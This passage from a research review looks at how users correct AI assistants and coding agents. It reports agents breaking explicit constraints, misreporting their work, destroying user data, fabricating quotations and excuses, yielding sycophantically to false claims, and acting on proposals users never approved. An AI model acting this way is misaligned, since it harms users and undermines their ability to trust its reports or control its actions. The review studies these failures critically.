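The survival figures probably overstate how much agent-written code users keep. They cover only the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could clearly match to commits, and they exclude those where humans wrote all the committed code. That exclusion would remove any session in which the agent wrote code and the user kept none of it. In the April 2026 release, only 44.3% of agent-written lines reached a commit. Agents may have improved since then, but the number of projects also grew from 205 to 707, so the April figure and the later one come from rather different groups of developers.

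### Kinds of misalignment

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what developers object to. They analysed 20,574 sessions from editors and the command line, including 5,785 from an earlier version of SWE-chat. They define *misalignment* as a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back.

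GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes. A second pass removed almost half because the conversation didn't support them, often because the model had criticised something the developer never complained about. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of those 200 genuine.

This stricter test finds far fewer problems than SWE-chat's pushback labels do, with 0.051 episodes per turn on the command line, about a ninth of SWE-chat's 46% pushback rate, and 0.132 in editors. The gap is another reason not to read 46% as a failure rate. It doesn't mean that eight in nine pushback messages were harmless, because one episode can include several complaints and the method is designed to miss episodes rather than count false ones.

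An episode can belong to more than one of these kinds:

| Kind | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit constraint | 38.3% | Turning a small database change into a full migration |
| Misreading what the developer wants | 27.0% | Adding endless scrolling when asked for pagination |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.6% | Declaring a feature complete just before it fails |
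| Writing faulty code | 17.8% | Adding a test that expects the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.6% | Blaming old settings for errors in the current code |
| Going beyond the request | 10.2% | Changing a slide's shape when asked a question about it |
| Running a faulty command | 2.9% | Using syntax that the command line doesn't accept |

The slide example shows how an agent can read too much into indirect feedback. When the developer asked "why is slide 2 showing landscape", the agent took the question as a complaint and changed the presentation's proportions, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. An agent that treats every question as a correction will make this mistake. However, 12 of the 19 corrections in *Ask, Don't Equip* were phrased as questions, so an agent that took every question literally would have missed them.

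GPT-5.4 also judged what caused each breakdown. It attributed 36.5% to the agent not following a clear instruction, 15.4% to an underspecified request and 11.1% to the agent acting before looking at enough of the project. It couldn't determine the cause of 26.9%. The largest category explains little, because it covers cases where no more specific cause fits, and saying that an agent broke a rule because it didn't follow instructions mostly restates the problem. Human annotators agreed on the cause only 65% of the time.

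Underspecification still seems less important here than in ordinary Claude chats, where vague requests contributed to about 61% of conversations with friction. A coding agent can fill some gaps by reading the project, and developers often state rules that an agent can break. The difference may also arise partly because the two studies asked their annotating models different questions. Underspecified requests led to 44.1% of the episodes where the agent misread the developer's wishes.

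In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of them, the agent repeatedly changed a login system's settings, and the developer said this had destroyed user data.

Only 9.3% of episodes have a visible resolution in the logs. Of those, the agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91.5% and on its own in 3.0%, and the developer took over in 5.5%. Tang and colleagues see this as evidence that safety depends on developers watching closely. They may be right, but the result is largely due to how an episode is defined. An episode counts only if the developer objects, so the data exclude mistakes that the agent corrects before anyone comments.

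Developers rarely say that a fix worked, so the 90.7% of cases without a stated resolution must include many that were fixed. Starting a new session didn't reliably end the trouble. After a session with misalignment, the next session in the same project also had misalignment 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without it. Difficult projects would produce the same pattern even if problems never carried over from one session to the next.

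The rate of misalignment per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, broken constraints and misreported work made up a growing share of the episodes, and faulty code a shrinking share. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more reliably than it rewards following a developer's rules.

### Who makes the decisions

Developers leave much of the detail to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged whether the user or the agent had made each one. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

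A person can correct a few details and still leave most of them to the agent, so this finding may be consistent with the frequent nitpicking in SWE-chat. The boundary between planning and execution is also loose, because choosing an approach counts as planning. "Use the library we already have" might therefore be a planning decision in one study and a correction to the agent's execution in the other.

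Each user message led to about ten actions by Claude on average. Those actions can include many small choices that the user never discusses and may not notice, so the 20% figure doesn't mean that users knowingly accepted the other 80%.

Users who appeared more expert in the task succeeded more often with the agent. Sessions rated as novice ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These comparisons adjust for the kind and estimated value of the work. But the measures of expertise and success overlap, as the measures did in Potts and Sudhof's study of fluency. The expertise rating is based partly on who corrects whom, and explicit approval from the user can help verify a success.

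### Why the counts of questions differ

SWE-chat found that Claude Code asks for clarification on only about 3% of turns. This conflicts with Anthropic's earlier *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which found that Claude Code stops to ask more often than users interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026) reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked a question on 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it on 7.1%.

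The studies probably count different things. SWE-chat's example of clarification is a call to AskUserQuestion, a tool that shows the user a set of options. The dataset contains 8,601 of these calls, or about 3.8 per 100 user messages, which is close to the reported rate. If SWE-chat counted only those calls, it missed every question that Claude asked at the end of an ordinary reply.

Anthropic instead had Claude read the sessions and work out why it had stopped. Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), request passwords or other access (12%), and seek approval (11%). Claude could make many of these stops without calling the tool.

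Claude also asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so an average over all turns will be lower than 16.4%. SWE-chat covers different users and a later period, January to September 2026. Anthropic warns that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before changing any files, may affect how often it asks. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require counting both sets of logs in the same way.

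Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of dissatisfaction. In Anthropic's data, new users interrupted Claude on about 5% of turns and experienced users on about 9%, even though experienced users more often let it act without approving each step. Experienced users seem to have moved from checking every action to watching and stepping in when needed. Users made about 32% of interruptions to supply missing context or a correction, 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone.

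An agent may ask a question for reasons other than learning what the user wants. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, 24 of the 35 structured questions Claude Code asked included an option to stop or accept the work as it stood.

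## User studies of why feedback is sparse and vague

A message like "try again" could come from someone who is in a hurry, can't say what is wrong, or doesn't expect an explanation to help. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people directly, interviewing 16 of them for half an hour each about conversations with assistants that had gone wrong and what they did next. Eleven came from large technology companies and universities and used assistants for work such as coding, research and writing. The other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, mostly wanted things like medical help, clothing recommendations and facts.

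### Reasons people give

Ten of the 16 participants complained that assistants lose track of the original goal. When something went wrong, participants often started by repeating or rewording the request. "Out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it," one said. If that failed, they started a new chat, tried another assistant, or took a flawed answer and fixed it themselves.

Many users doubted that explaining the problem would be worth the effort. One gave up when an assistant got basic things wrong more than twice, and another after 15 to 20 minutes without success. Others couldn't describe what they wanted, especially where things should go in an image. One held back feedback because they were still learning the subject from the answers. Some only skimmed the structure of an answer, so they had no errors to report. Four of the five inexperienced users hadn't realised that they could give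 feedback at all.

Sharma and colleagues sort the problems into four "feedback barriers", based on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. They argue that lapses by the assistant and by the user make each other worse.

| Barrier | The assistant's part | The user's part |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Drifts away from the goal | Restarts or leaves |
| Verifiability | Invents facts or sources | Skips checking |
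| Communication | Apologises and repeats itself, or doesn't ask what an unclear request means | Can't express what is wrong |
| Informativeness | Leaves things out or makes changes nobody wanted | Says only "try again" or "that's not right" |

The last column partly restates the question, since saying only "try again" is the behaviour that needs explaining. The interviews are more useful because they point to causes with different remedies. A good question from the assistant may help someone who can't find the words, but it would only annoy someone who would rather fix the sentence by hand.

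Some of these accounts fit the logs. Rephrasing was the most common kind of feedback in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' sample, and Shaikh and colleagues found that some users restarted and that assistants almost never asked for clarification. But giving up seems more typical in the interviews than in the logs. In the Claude conversations with friction, about half of users repaired the problem directly, and people working with coding agents correct them constantly. The interviewers asked about breakdowns, so people probably described their worst conversations. Logs have the opposite bias because they contain little from people who left. Sixteen interviews can show that people have these reasons, but not how common each one is.

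### Tools that make feedback easier

Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface similar to ChatGPT that runs on GPT-4o. Users can comment on a highlighted passage, undo a step, compare two answers side by side, or ask how the model interpreted their feedback. They can also use ready-made instructions and get advice on a message before sending it. A separate panel shows short questions from the model, meant to turn a vague reaction into a specific instruction.

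Twenty people, again recruited through technology companies and universities, completed two writing tasks, one with ChatGPT and one with FeedbackGPT, in random order. They chose from topics such as a fellowship application and a plan to improve their neighbourhood, and spent at least 20 minutes on each task. The tasks drew on personal experience, so the assistant needed information that only the participant had. The researchers defined feedback as any later message meant to shape the assistant's next output.

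| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that refers to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback that says what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback that is clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length of a feedback message | 242 characters | 585 characters |
| Participants' rating of the output, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Participants' rating of their productivity, out of 5 | 3.63 | 3.65 |

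The differences in goal references, specificity and length were statistically significant, but the other three were not. Part of the gain in specificity comes from the tool itself, because when someone comments on a highlighted sentence, FeedbackGPT adds both the sentence and the comment to the message, which makes clear where the change should go. If the character counts include those sentences, some of the extra length is text the assistant wrote. Sharma and colleagues also conclude that the tools made feedback more frequent, but longer messages aren't evidence of that.

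One of their examples of unclear feedback is "trim to 950 words", which specifies the length but leaves the assistant to decide what to cut. A user who doesn't care which sentences go has no reason to write more.

It is unclear whether the better feedback produced better writing, because participants rated their own results and rated them almost equally. The tools seem to have made explaining easier without reducing the work much, since nine of the 20 participants felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them.

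The test also provides little evidence about the most common complaint from the interviews, that the assistant loses track of the goal. This happened in only 1.5% of turns with ChatGPT and 3.5% with FeedbackGPT, probably because the assistant has less opportunity to drift in short writing tasks than in hours of work on one project.

An hour-long session also can't show whether people would keep using such tools. In *Steering While It Speaks*, Ouilhet Olmos (2026) reports a four-week study in which he was the only participant. He built buttons that made a spoken morning briefing more general or more concrete. All five presses during playback worked, but after steering five of seven briefings in the first week, he steered only two of the next 12. He noted that some briefings were fine as they were, that he didn't want to break his concentration, and that he couldn't use the buttons while walking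 or exercising. The interface also changed after the first week, and he was travelling for most of the last, so the drop has several possible causes. He judged that 16 of 18 briefings had "landed", so the study can show very little about whether steering helped.

### Correcting an answer that is plainly wrong

Close readings of transcripts can show how people choose between a hint, a correction and silence when they already know the right answer. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025), a master's thesis at Radboud University, uses conversation analysis. Erdal found 24 WildChat conversations in which users kept returning to an error, and analysed six of them closely.

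In one conversation from June 2023, a user wanted a paragraph about *Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec*, a Canadian case that upheld a patient's right to refuse further treatment. The user gave only the name of the case, and GPT-3.5 wrote about a woman sterilised without her consent. The user sent the name again without comment and got much the same story. Within half a minute, they made the request again in a new chat. This time the response was about a teenager whose parents had refused to let her have blood transfusions.

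This time the user said the answer was incorrect and the case was about the right to withdraw care. The assistant apologised, agreed, and described a woman in a vegetative state whose husband and parents disagreed about her feeding tube. The user replied that the woman had made the choice herself. The assistant agreed again, then said she was in a coma and couldn't make decisions. The user finally pasted in about 175 words from a published source, and the assistant paraphrased them.

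The user implicitly accepted this version by asking for a paragraph on the moral complexity of the case. In it, the assistant wrote that the parents had opposed her decision, which contradicted the pasted text. The user asked for a rewrite that didn't mention the family, without pointing out the error. They thanked the assistant for the result and returned to the same chat 11 hours later for more help with the topic.

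The user seems to have known the facts from the start but tried the options that took the least effort first. They supplied the full facts only after five wrong paragraphs. This fits well with Clark and Brennan's account of saving effort and with the interviewees' habit of repeating a request. But this user persisted longer than the interviewee who gave up once an assistant got basic things wrong more than twice, perhaps because the user needed the text for an essay.

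Labels on individual messages would miss some of this. The first chat stops after a repeated request, with no complaint. The request to leave out the family looks like a new preference, although Erdal reads it as a way of fixing the error. That reading is plausible, but the user may just have wanted the family left out.

Other users were vague on purpose. One quoted a hymn, and the assistant named the wrong one. The user said it was the wrong song, rejected a second guess with "thats wrong", and gave the title, in capitals, only after a third guess. Erdal interprets this as the user holding the assistant responsible for working out the answer. The user clearly could have given the title sooner, so a bare "that's wrong" doesn't always mean that someone can't explain the problem.

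Another user opened a web page that an assistant had cited for a passage of ancient Greek literature and couldn't find the quotation. They told the assistant, which gave the same quotation again. They then asked for the full text of the section, apparently as a test, since they could already see it on the page. The assistant invented more text, and the user left. Their last message in the log is an ordinary request, with no sign afterward that they had stopped trusting the answers.

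When a user complains, the assistant doesn't necessarily give an honest explanation. After three dead links to a laptop support page, one user wrote the complaint that gives the thesis its title. The assistant replied that the address might have changed since it last checked, but it had never checked. This kind of explanation could mislead the user about how to avoid the problem next time.

Erdal found these conversations by searching for words of correction and for repeated apologies from the assistant, so they can't show how common this persistence is. They also involve WildChat's older models, and an assistant that looks up the court case would probably get it right sooner.

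People were adapting to chatbots before LLMs. Rapp, Boldi and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborating with a Text-Based Chatbot*, studied 1,060 conversations from one day in September 2019 with the customer service chatbot of TIM, an Italian telecoms company. The chatbot matched each request to a fixed set of tasks, and when it couldn't, it often asked the user to repeat the request more simply. Users dropped details, simplified their grammar or swapped one word for another. When a message was too short, they added to it, so that "New iban" became a full sentence about changing a direct debit account. They seldom repeated a message word for word, and doing so rarely worked.

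In more than two thirds of the conversations, users kept trying to work with the chatbot despite misunderstandings. Many had an urgent reason, such as an unwanted charge or a broken internet connection, and the company's other channels weren't always responsive. The researchers had also removed conversations in which people only greeted the chatbot or typed nothing, which makes users look more persistent. But users probably also kept trying because the chatbot admitted when it hadn't understood. An LLM that misreads a request usually gives a fluent answer anyway, so the user has to notice the problem before they can correct it. Unwillingness may therefore explain less of today's sparse feedback than the interviewees' talk of laziness suggests.

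### What approval is worth

The user's thanks in the court case conversation are fairly good evidence that the last paragraph was right, because the user knew the facts. Approval from someone who can't check an answer is weaker evidence and may mostly reflect how pleasant the conversation was.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of a GPT-5.4-mini assistant that differed in *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them. The default version had no extra instructions. The other three had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. All four scored almost the same on an ordinary knowledge test. Naveed and Fain then had a simulated user repeatedly argue for wrong answers to factual questions, and measured how often each version still ended with the right answer.

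Separately, 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three policy questions: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Afterwards they rated the assistant on five-point scales. The last two columns show how much higher they rated each version than the accuracy-first one, after statistical adjustment.

| Version | Right answers under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
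|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People also trusted the accuracy-first version less than the default, by about half a point. They rated neither sycophantic version significantly differently from the default, even though the strongly sycophantic one abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure. A developer who looked only at approval would have no reason to prefer the default to the strongly sycophantic version, which matters even more if approval is also used in training.

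This doesn't mean that people prefer wrong answers. The participants never saw the factual test, and the policy questions have no agreed right answer, so they had little chance to discover how easily an assistant would give way. They may also have been reacting to tone, since the accuracy-first instructions called for direct pushback and no unnecessary praise, while the sycophantic ones called for warmth. Testing an assistant that disagreed warmly would help separate the two explanations.

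People changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with similar rates for all four versions, but the direction of change differed. Compared with the default, the accuracy-first version moved people about 0.36 points on a five-point scale towards disagreeing with the policy statements, which isn't necessarily away from their original view or towards a better one. People also became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the default. This could benefit someone who was overconfident, but it may also have made the conversation less enjoyable.

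In a second experiment, 198 other people drafted two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They then revised the drafts themselves after feedback from one of the four versions. Average scores from an automatic grader rose by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale, with no detectable difference in final quality between versions. Short complaint emails may be too easy to write for a difference to show. Someone revising a contract or a scientific argument depends more on hearing about serious mistakes, so flattery could harm them more.

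## Tests in which the researchers know what the user wants

A conversation log rarely contains the user's full goal, so researchers usually can't tell from it whether the assistant inferred that goal. They can instead write the goal down first, build a conversation around it and score the result against it. The user in these tests is usually a program following a script or a set of rules, and the tests don't establish how closely such programs resemble people.

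### Requirements that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. One is a school maths problem about a boy called Jay, who is preparing for a snowball fight. In the split version, a simulated user reveals the problem one message at a time:

1. When will Jay be ready for the fight?
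2. He is fighting his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

An assistant that answers after the fourth message will say three hours. The fifth message changes the answer to five hours, because Jay now gains only 12 snowballs an hour. The assistant has to drop its earlier answer, even though the user never says it was wrong.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has all the pieces, chooses the one that best fits the conversation so far, and rewords it. For example, if the assistant asks how many snowballs Jay needs, the user can reply with the piece that gives the number. The conversation ends when the assistant answers correctly or the pieces run out, so the assistant may get several attempts.

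Laban and colleagues compared giving an instruction in pieces over several turns with giving it in a single message, either as originally written or as a bulleted list of the pieces. They used the list to check whether splitting the instruction lost information. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with ten runs of each instruction. On average, models did 95% as well with the list as with the original, but only 61% as well when the pieces arrived over several turns. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 96.6% to 72.6% on writing Python functions and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries.

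In a smaller test, splitting an instruction into just two pieces made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini perform worse. Their performance didn't drop when they translated a document a few sentences at a time, because new sentences didn't require them to rework the earlier ones. The difficulty seems to arise when a late detail changes the whole answer.

To separate lower ability from lower reliability, Laban and colleagues looked at the spread of scores $S$ over the ten runs of each instruction:

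$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}(S) \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

$P_{90}$, the 90th percentile, represents a good run, and $P_{10}$, the 10th, represents a bad one. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly keep their ability but become much less reliable.

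These measures exaggerate the contrast on the four kinds of task where an answer is either right or wrong. A model that succeeds in two to eight of its ten runs scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability, so a fall from ten correct runs to two would count entirely as lost reliability. The safer conclusion is that models can often solve the split version but don't do so consistently. That supports Laban and colleagues' advice that users whose conversation has gone wrong should ask the assistant to summarise the requirements and take the summary to a new chat.

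The researchers blame four habits: answering before the user has given all the details, building on earlier wrong answers, giving too much weight to the first and last messages, and writing long replies full of assumptions. One experiment shows that the earlier conversation lowers scores. When the user ended by repeating every requirement in a single message, GPT-4o's average over four tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when it received the same requirements with no conversation before them.

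In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the assistant's own replies cause the drop in scores. They took finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last answer again. The average score rose from 55.0% to 57.7%, only about a seventh of the average loss. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that require commands to other software, but fell by 13 points on Python functions, where an earlier draft probably gives the model something useful to revise. An assistant would therefore have to select which of its replies to disregard.

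By the last message, the simulated user has stated every requirement, so the test measures how well an assistant combines what the user has told it. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the assistant can infer something unsaid, such as Rosa's reason for avoiding hills. Laban and colleagues think real conversations go worse than simulated ones, because real users change their minds and give up. But real users can also say "that's wrong", which the simulated user never does.

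### How newer models do

The loss in accuracy has shrunk since 2025, though estimates of its size differ widely. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the loss fell from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026). On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Li and colleagues compared old and new models more directly by testing them in the same way. When the instructions arrived in pieces, GPT-4o lost 19.3 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7, about 30% less than GPT-4o.

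In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Junle Chen, Wei Chen and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss, with average accuracy falling from 91.7% to 55.4% across eight models and four kinds of task. Luna lost about 30 points, judging by their figures. The results differ partly because Li and colleagues also included two writing tasks, one of which showed little loss.

Some of the larger loss may come from the test itself. Five of the eight models, including the open model Gemma 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, solved 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks when given them in pieces. Such different models would probably not score so similarly if the test measured only their ability. Llama 3.1 8B scored best of the eight on software commands but worst on the other three kinds of task.

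One possible explanation is that only the final reply counts. If a task needs two commands and the assistant gives the first early on, it may give only the second at the end and fail, even though a user might be happy. That would also explain why erasing the earlier replies helped all five models Li and colleagues tested on these tasks. On Python tasks, where people would expect the whole function in the last reply, Luna fell only from 96% to 93% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 97% to 88%.

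Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, separated three things a user might do after the first request. Someone looking for a restaurant in New York might add that they are vegan, change New York to Brooklyn, or move on to booking a table. The researchers worked backwards from existing test questions, so that every conversation ended on a question with a known answer. These are the results for GPT 5.5 on school maths problems:

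| What the user does after the first message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the whole problem comes at once) | 99.0% |
| Adds details twice | 96.0% |
| Changes details twice | 97.0% |
| Switches to a related question twice | 87.5% |
| All six of these changes | 80.5% |

Most of the drop in performance here came from switching questions, while adding details late had little effect. Tack and colleagues also asked an older model, GPT 5.1, to state what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after two added details and 82% of the time after two switches. A person might struggle too, since the simulated user mentions only what has changed and the assistant must work out which earlier facts still apply.

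The results for other tasks are harder to interpret. On 50 software problems, GPT 5.5 fell only from 86% to 80% after all six changes, while GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell to zero. Tack and colleagues say that several agents, including GPT 5.1, reached the limit of 100 tool calls per turn, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean that the model misunderstood the user. In a search test, GPT 5.5 scored 46% after two late details but 57% after all six changes, which suggests that 100 questions were too few for a stable estimate. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also finds that performance drops on questions that require combining several facts, whether or not the model can look up documents.

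Training can remove much of the loss in performance. *You Changed Your Mind* uses two copies of one model. One copy is given the complete instruction and stays fixed, while the other is given the conversation and is trained to predict the same words as the first. This raised the average accuracy of four fairly small models by 10.8 points. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that its models recovered 75% to 100% of the loss by teaching themselves. Since the models already perform well when given the complete instruction, the training mainly has to teach them to do the same when the instruction is spread across several messages.

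### Users who don't yet know what they want

In all these tests, the user has a complete set of requirements and reveals it slowly. Real users often don't have a complete set, as some of Sharma and colleagues' interviewees admitted. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates this kind of user.

The simulated user's wishes form a tree that runs from vague to specific. In one example, the user asks for a poem with an animal in it. "A pet" is one level below "animal", and "a cat" and "indoors" are one level below "a pet". The user is aware of only the vaguest wishes at first and discovers the others one level at a time. It can't ask for anything it isn't yet aware of.

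Suppose the user knows only that the poem should be about a pet. If the assistant asks "What type of pet?", the user has no answer and the conversation makes no progress. If the assistant writes a poem about a cat, the user can recognise that this is right without having to describe it first, and can ask for a cat from then on. A poem about a rabbit can also help, because after enough near misses the user realises what is missing.

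A question can work just as well if it names the right option, because the assistant has then offered something concrete. Under the simulator's rules, "Should the pet be a cat?" makes the user aware of the wish, just as a poem about a cat does.

Kim and colleagues used this simulator to train assistants. They gave each reply a reward:

$$R = (\text{wishes known after the reply} - \text{wishes known before}) - \text{length penalty}$$

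The penalty applies only to long replies and is never more than 1, so discovering one more wish always at least offsets it. The researchers trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, on creative writing, technical writing and drawing. The trained models discovered about 10% more wishes than the best alternatives and wrote about a third less text. The alternatives included CollabLLM, a model trained to collaborate mainly by asking clarifying questions.

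Simply instructing the original models to help users discover what they wanted had mixed results. Qwen offered concrete options, and its discovery score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Llama mostly asked questions the simulated users couldn't answer, and its score in drawing fell from 45.6% to 40.0%.

These results partly follow from the simulator's rules, which make open questions fail. Any model trained on the simulator will therefore learn to ask fewer of them. A real person asked what type of pet they want, however, might think and say "a cat", so the test with real people is more important. Kim and colleagues had 75 crowdworkers complete writing tasks without knowing which model they were using. Those using the DiscoverLLM model were more satisfied and finished sooner, and some said it seemed to anticipate what they wanted.

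An assistant can satisfy a user without discovering a wish the user already had. Someone who reads a good poem about a cat may only then decide that they want the poem to be about a cat. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator leaves out preferences that the assistant creates. The simulator also never drops a wish, unlike the coding users who change their goal partway through.

Drafts are most useful for helping people discover their tastes, and questions are better for facts they already know. Rosa may need to see a few plans before she knows what she means by "relaxed", but she can say at once whether anyone in her group has trouble with stairs.

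### Ideas that nobody adopted

People also raise ideas in conversation and then drop them. *You Changed Your Mind* tests how models handle this by having the user propose a change and then reject it. In one problem, a shopper is buying four bags, considers buying two, and decides to stay with four. The total should still be $300, but a model that calculates the total for two bags will get $150.

When the user raised and rejected a change, average accuracy fell by a further 8.1 points, from 55.4% to 47.4%. When the two extra messages only clarified a requirement, accuracy still fell by more than half that amount, so the rejected idea itself accounted for about 3.6 points. The effect doesn't depend on a long conversation, since raising and rejecting a change within a single message lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. By the paper's figures, a rejected change in conversation lowered accuracy by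 about 9 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 3 for Claude Sonnet 5.

An assistant can make the same mistake with its own ideas. Chen and colleagues, who also did the count of proposals in WildChat described earlier, built a benchmark to test this. In each of 160 scenarios, the assistant proposes a lasting arrangement, such as accepting every invitation whenever the user's calendar is free. Each scenario has five versions, for a total of 800 test cases. In four of them, the user accepts the proposal, accepts it within limits, ignores it, or accepts it and later changes it. In the fifth, the assistant never makes the proposal.

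The researchers placed these exchanges in histories of 18 sessions spread over two to five months. In the test, the user mentions that Kevin from work has invited them to birthday drinks and that their calendar is free. The agent should reply to Kevin if the user had accepted the arrangement, but check first if the user had ignored it and asked about grass stains.

The main score covers pairs of cases that differ only in whether the user accepted or ignored the proposal:

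$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\text{accepted}} \times s_i^{\text{ignored}}$$

Each $s$ is 1 if the agent did the right thing and 0 if it didn't, so a pair counts only when the agent gets both right. An agent that always acts or always asks scores 0.

Chen and colleagues tested four models with four memory systems, which condense old conversations into notes. No combination scored above 0.23 at telling agreement from silence, and most scored 0.11 or less. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between acting and asking would score 0.25 on average if those were the only options.

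Sometimes the error came from the notes. In one history, the assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors, and the user ignored the suggestion and asked when their passport expired. The memory system LangMem recorded "Prefers author-narrated audiobooks over celebrity-narrated editions", and all four agents later bought an audiobook on that basis without asking. Chen and colleagues also examined two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these agents kept an ignored proposal in memory, they stored it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time.

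The agents did just as badly when given the whole history, scoring between 0.03 and 0.14, so better notes would not be enough. In one case, the assistant had proposed sending market reports to clients without approval, and the user had changed the subject. All four agents later sent a report without checking.

Giving an agent more information can make it more likely to carry out proposals that the user ignored. With its ordinary notes from a memory system called Mem0, Qwen3.8-Flash carried out 26% of these proposals. When the researchers added the text of the proposals to the notes, the rate rose to 53%. When they also recorded whether the user had accepted each proposal, it fell to 29%, slightly above the rate with the ordinary notes alone.

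It did improve the paired score. The table shows what happened when the researchers wrote the notes themselves.

| What the notes contain | Qwen3.8-Flash | DeepSeek-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The proposals | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| The proposals and whether the user accepted them | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| The same, plus rules for when to act | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Letting DeepSeek reason before acting raised its score from 0.43 to 0.73 in a separate run with the status included. With the proposals alone, the score rose only from 0.04 to 0.07, because the notes omitted the user's response, which left the model nothing to reason from.

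Agents also went beyond the limits that users set. One user agreed to video calls "with Leah only". Given the full history, all four agents correctly set up a video call with Leah, but three of them also set one up with the user's editor, Priya, without asking.

Chen and colleagues' remedy, Grounding Layer, records who proposed what, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. Before the agent does anything with consequences, such as sending a message, a separate step checks the action against this record and the original conversation. Grounding Layer raised the paired score in all ten combinations they tried, to between 0.36 and 0.56. For Qwen with LangMem's notes, it cut the rate of acting without authority from 44% to 8%.

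Some of this gain is probably specific to the benchmark, because the checking step follows much the same rules that determine the right answers. The ledger may contribute less than the checks. When the researchers kept the rules and the access to old conversations but removed the ledger, DeepSeek's score with the memory system MemOS fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Qwen's fell only from 0.41 to 0.36, which could be chance.

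Most of the models were small and cheap, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a larger model might make much better use of the full history. The right action is also debatable in some cases. Human judges agreed with the benchmark's answer 88% of the time, and most of their disagreements were about agents that acted but stated their assumption. When Chen and colleagues counted such actions as correct, Hermes's score with Qwen rose from 0.21 to 0.37. The main test also leaves out implicit acceptance, the most common reaction in their WildChat sample.

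### Doubt without evidence

Users sometimes object to correct answers. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) describes a test of seven models in long conversations with repeated false statements and increasingly argumentative messages. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to endorse the false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics, and some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement.

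DeepSeek-R1 was rated the easiest to persuade, mainly because it often gave sarcastic replies that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably. Its rating may therefore reflect the scoring more than how easily the model is persuaded.

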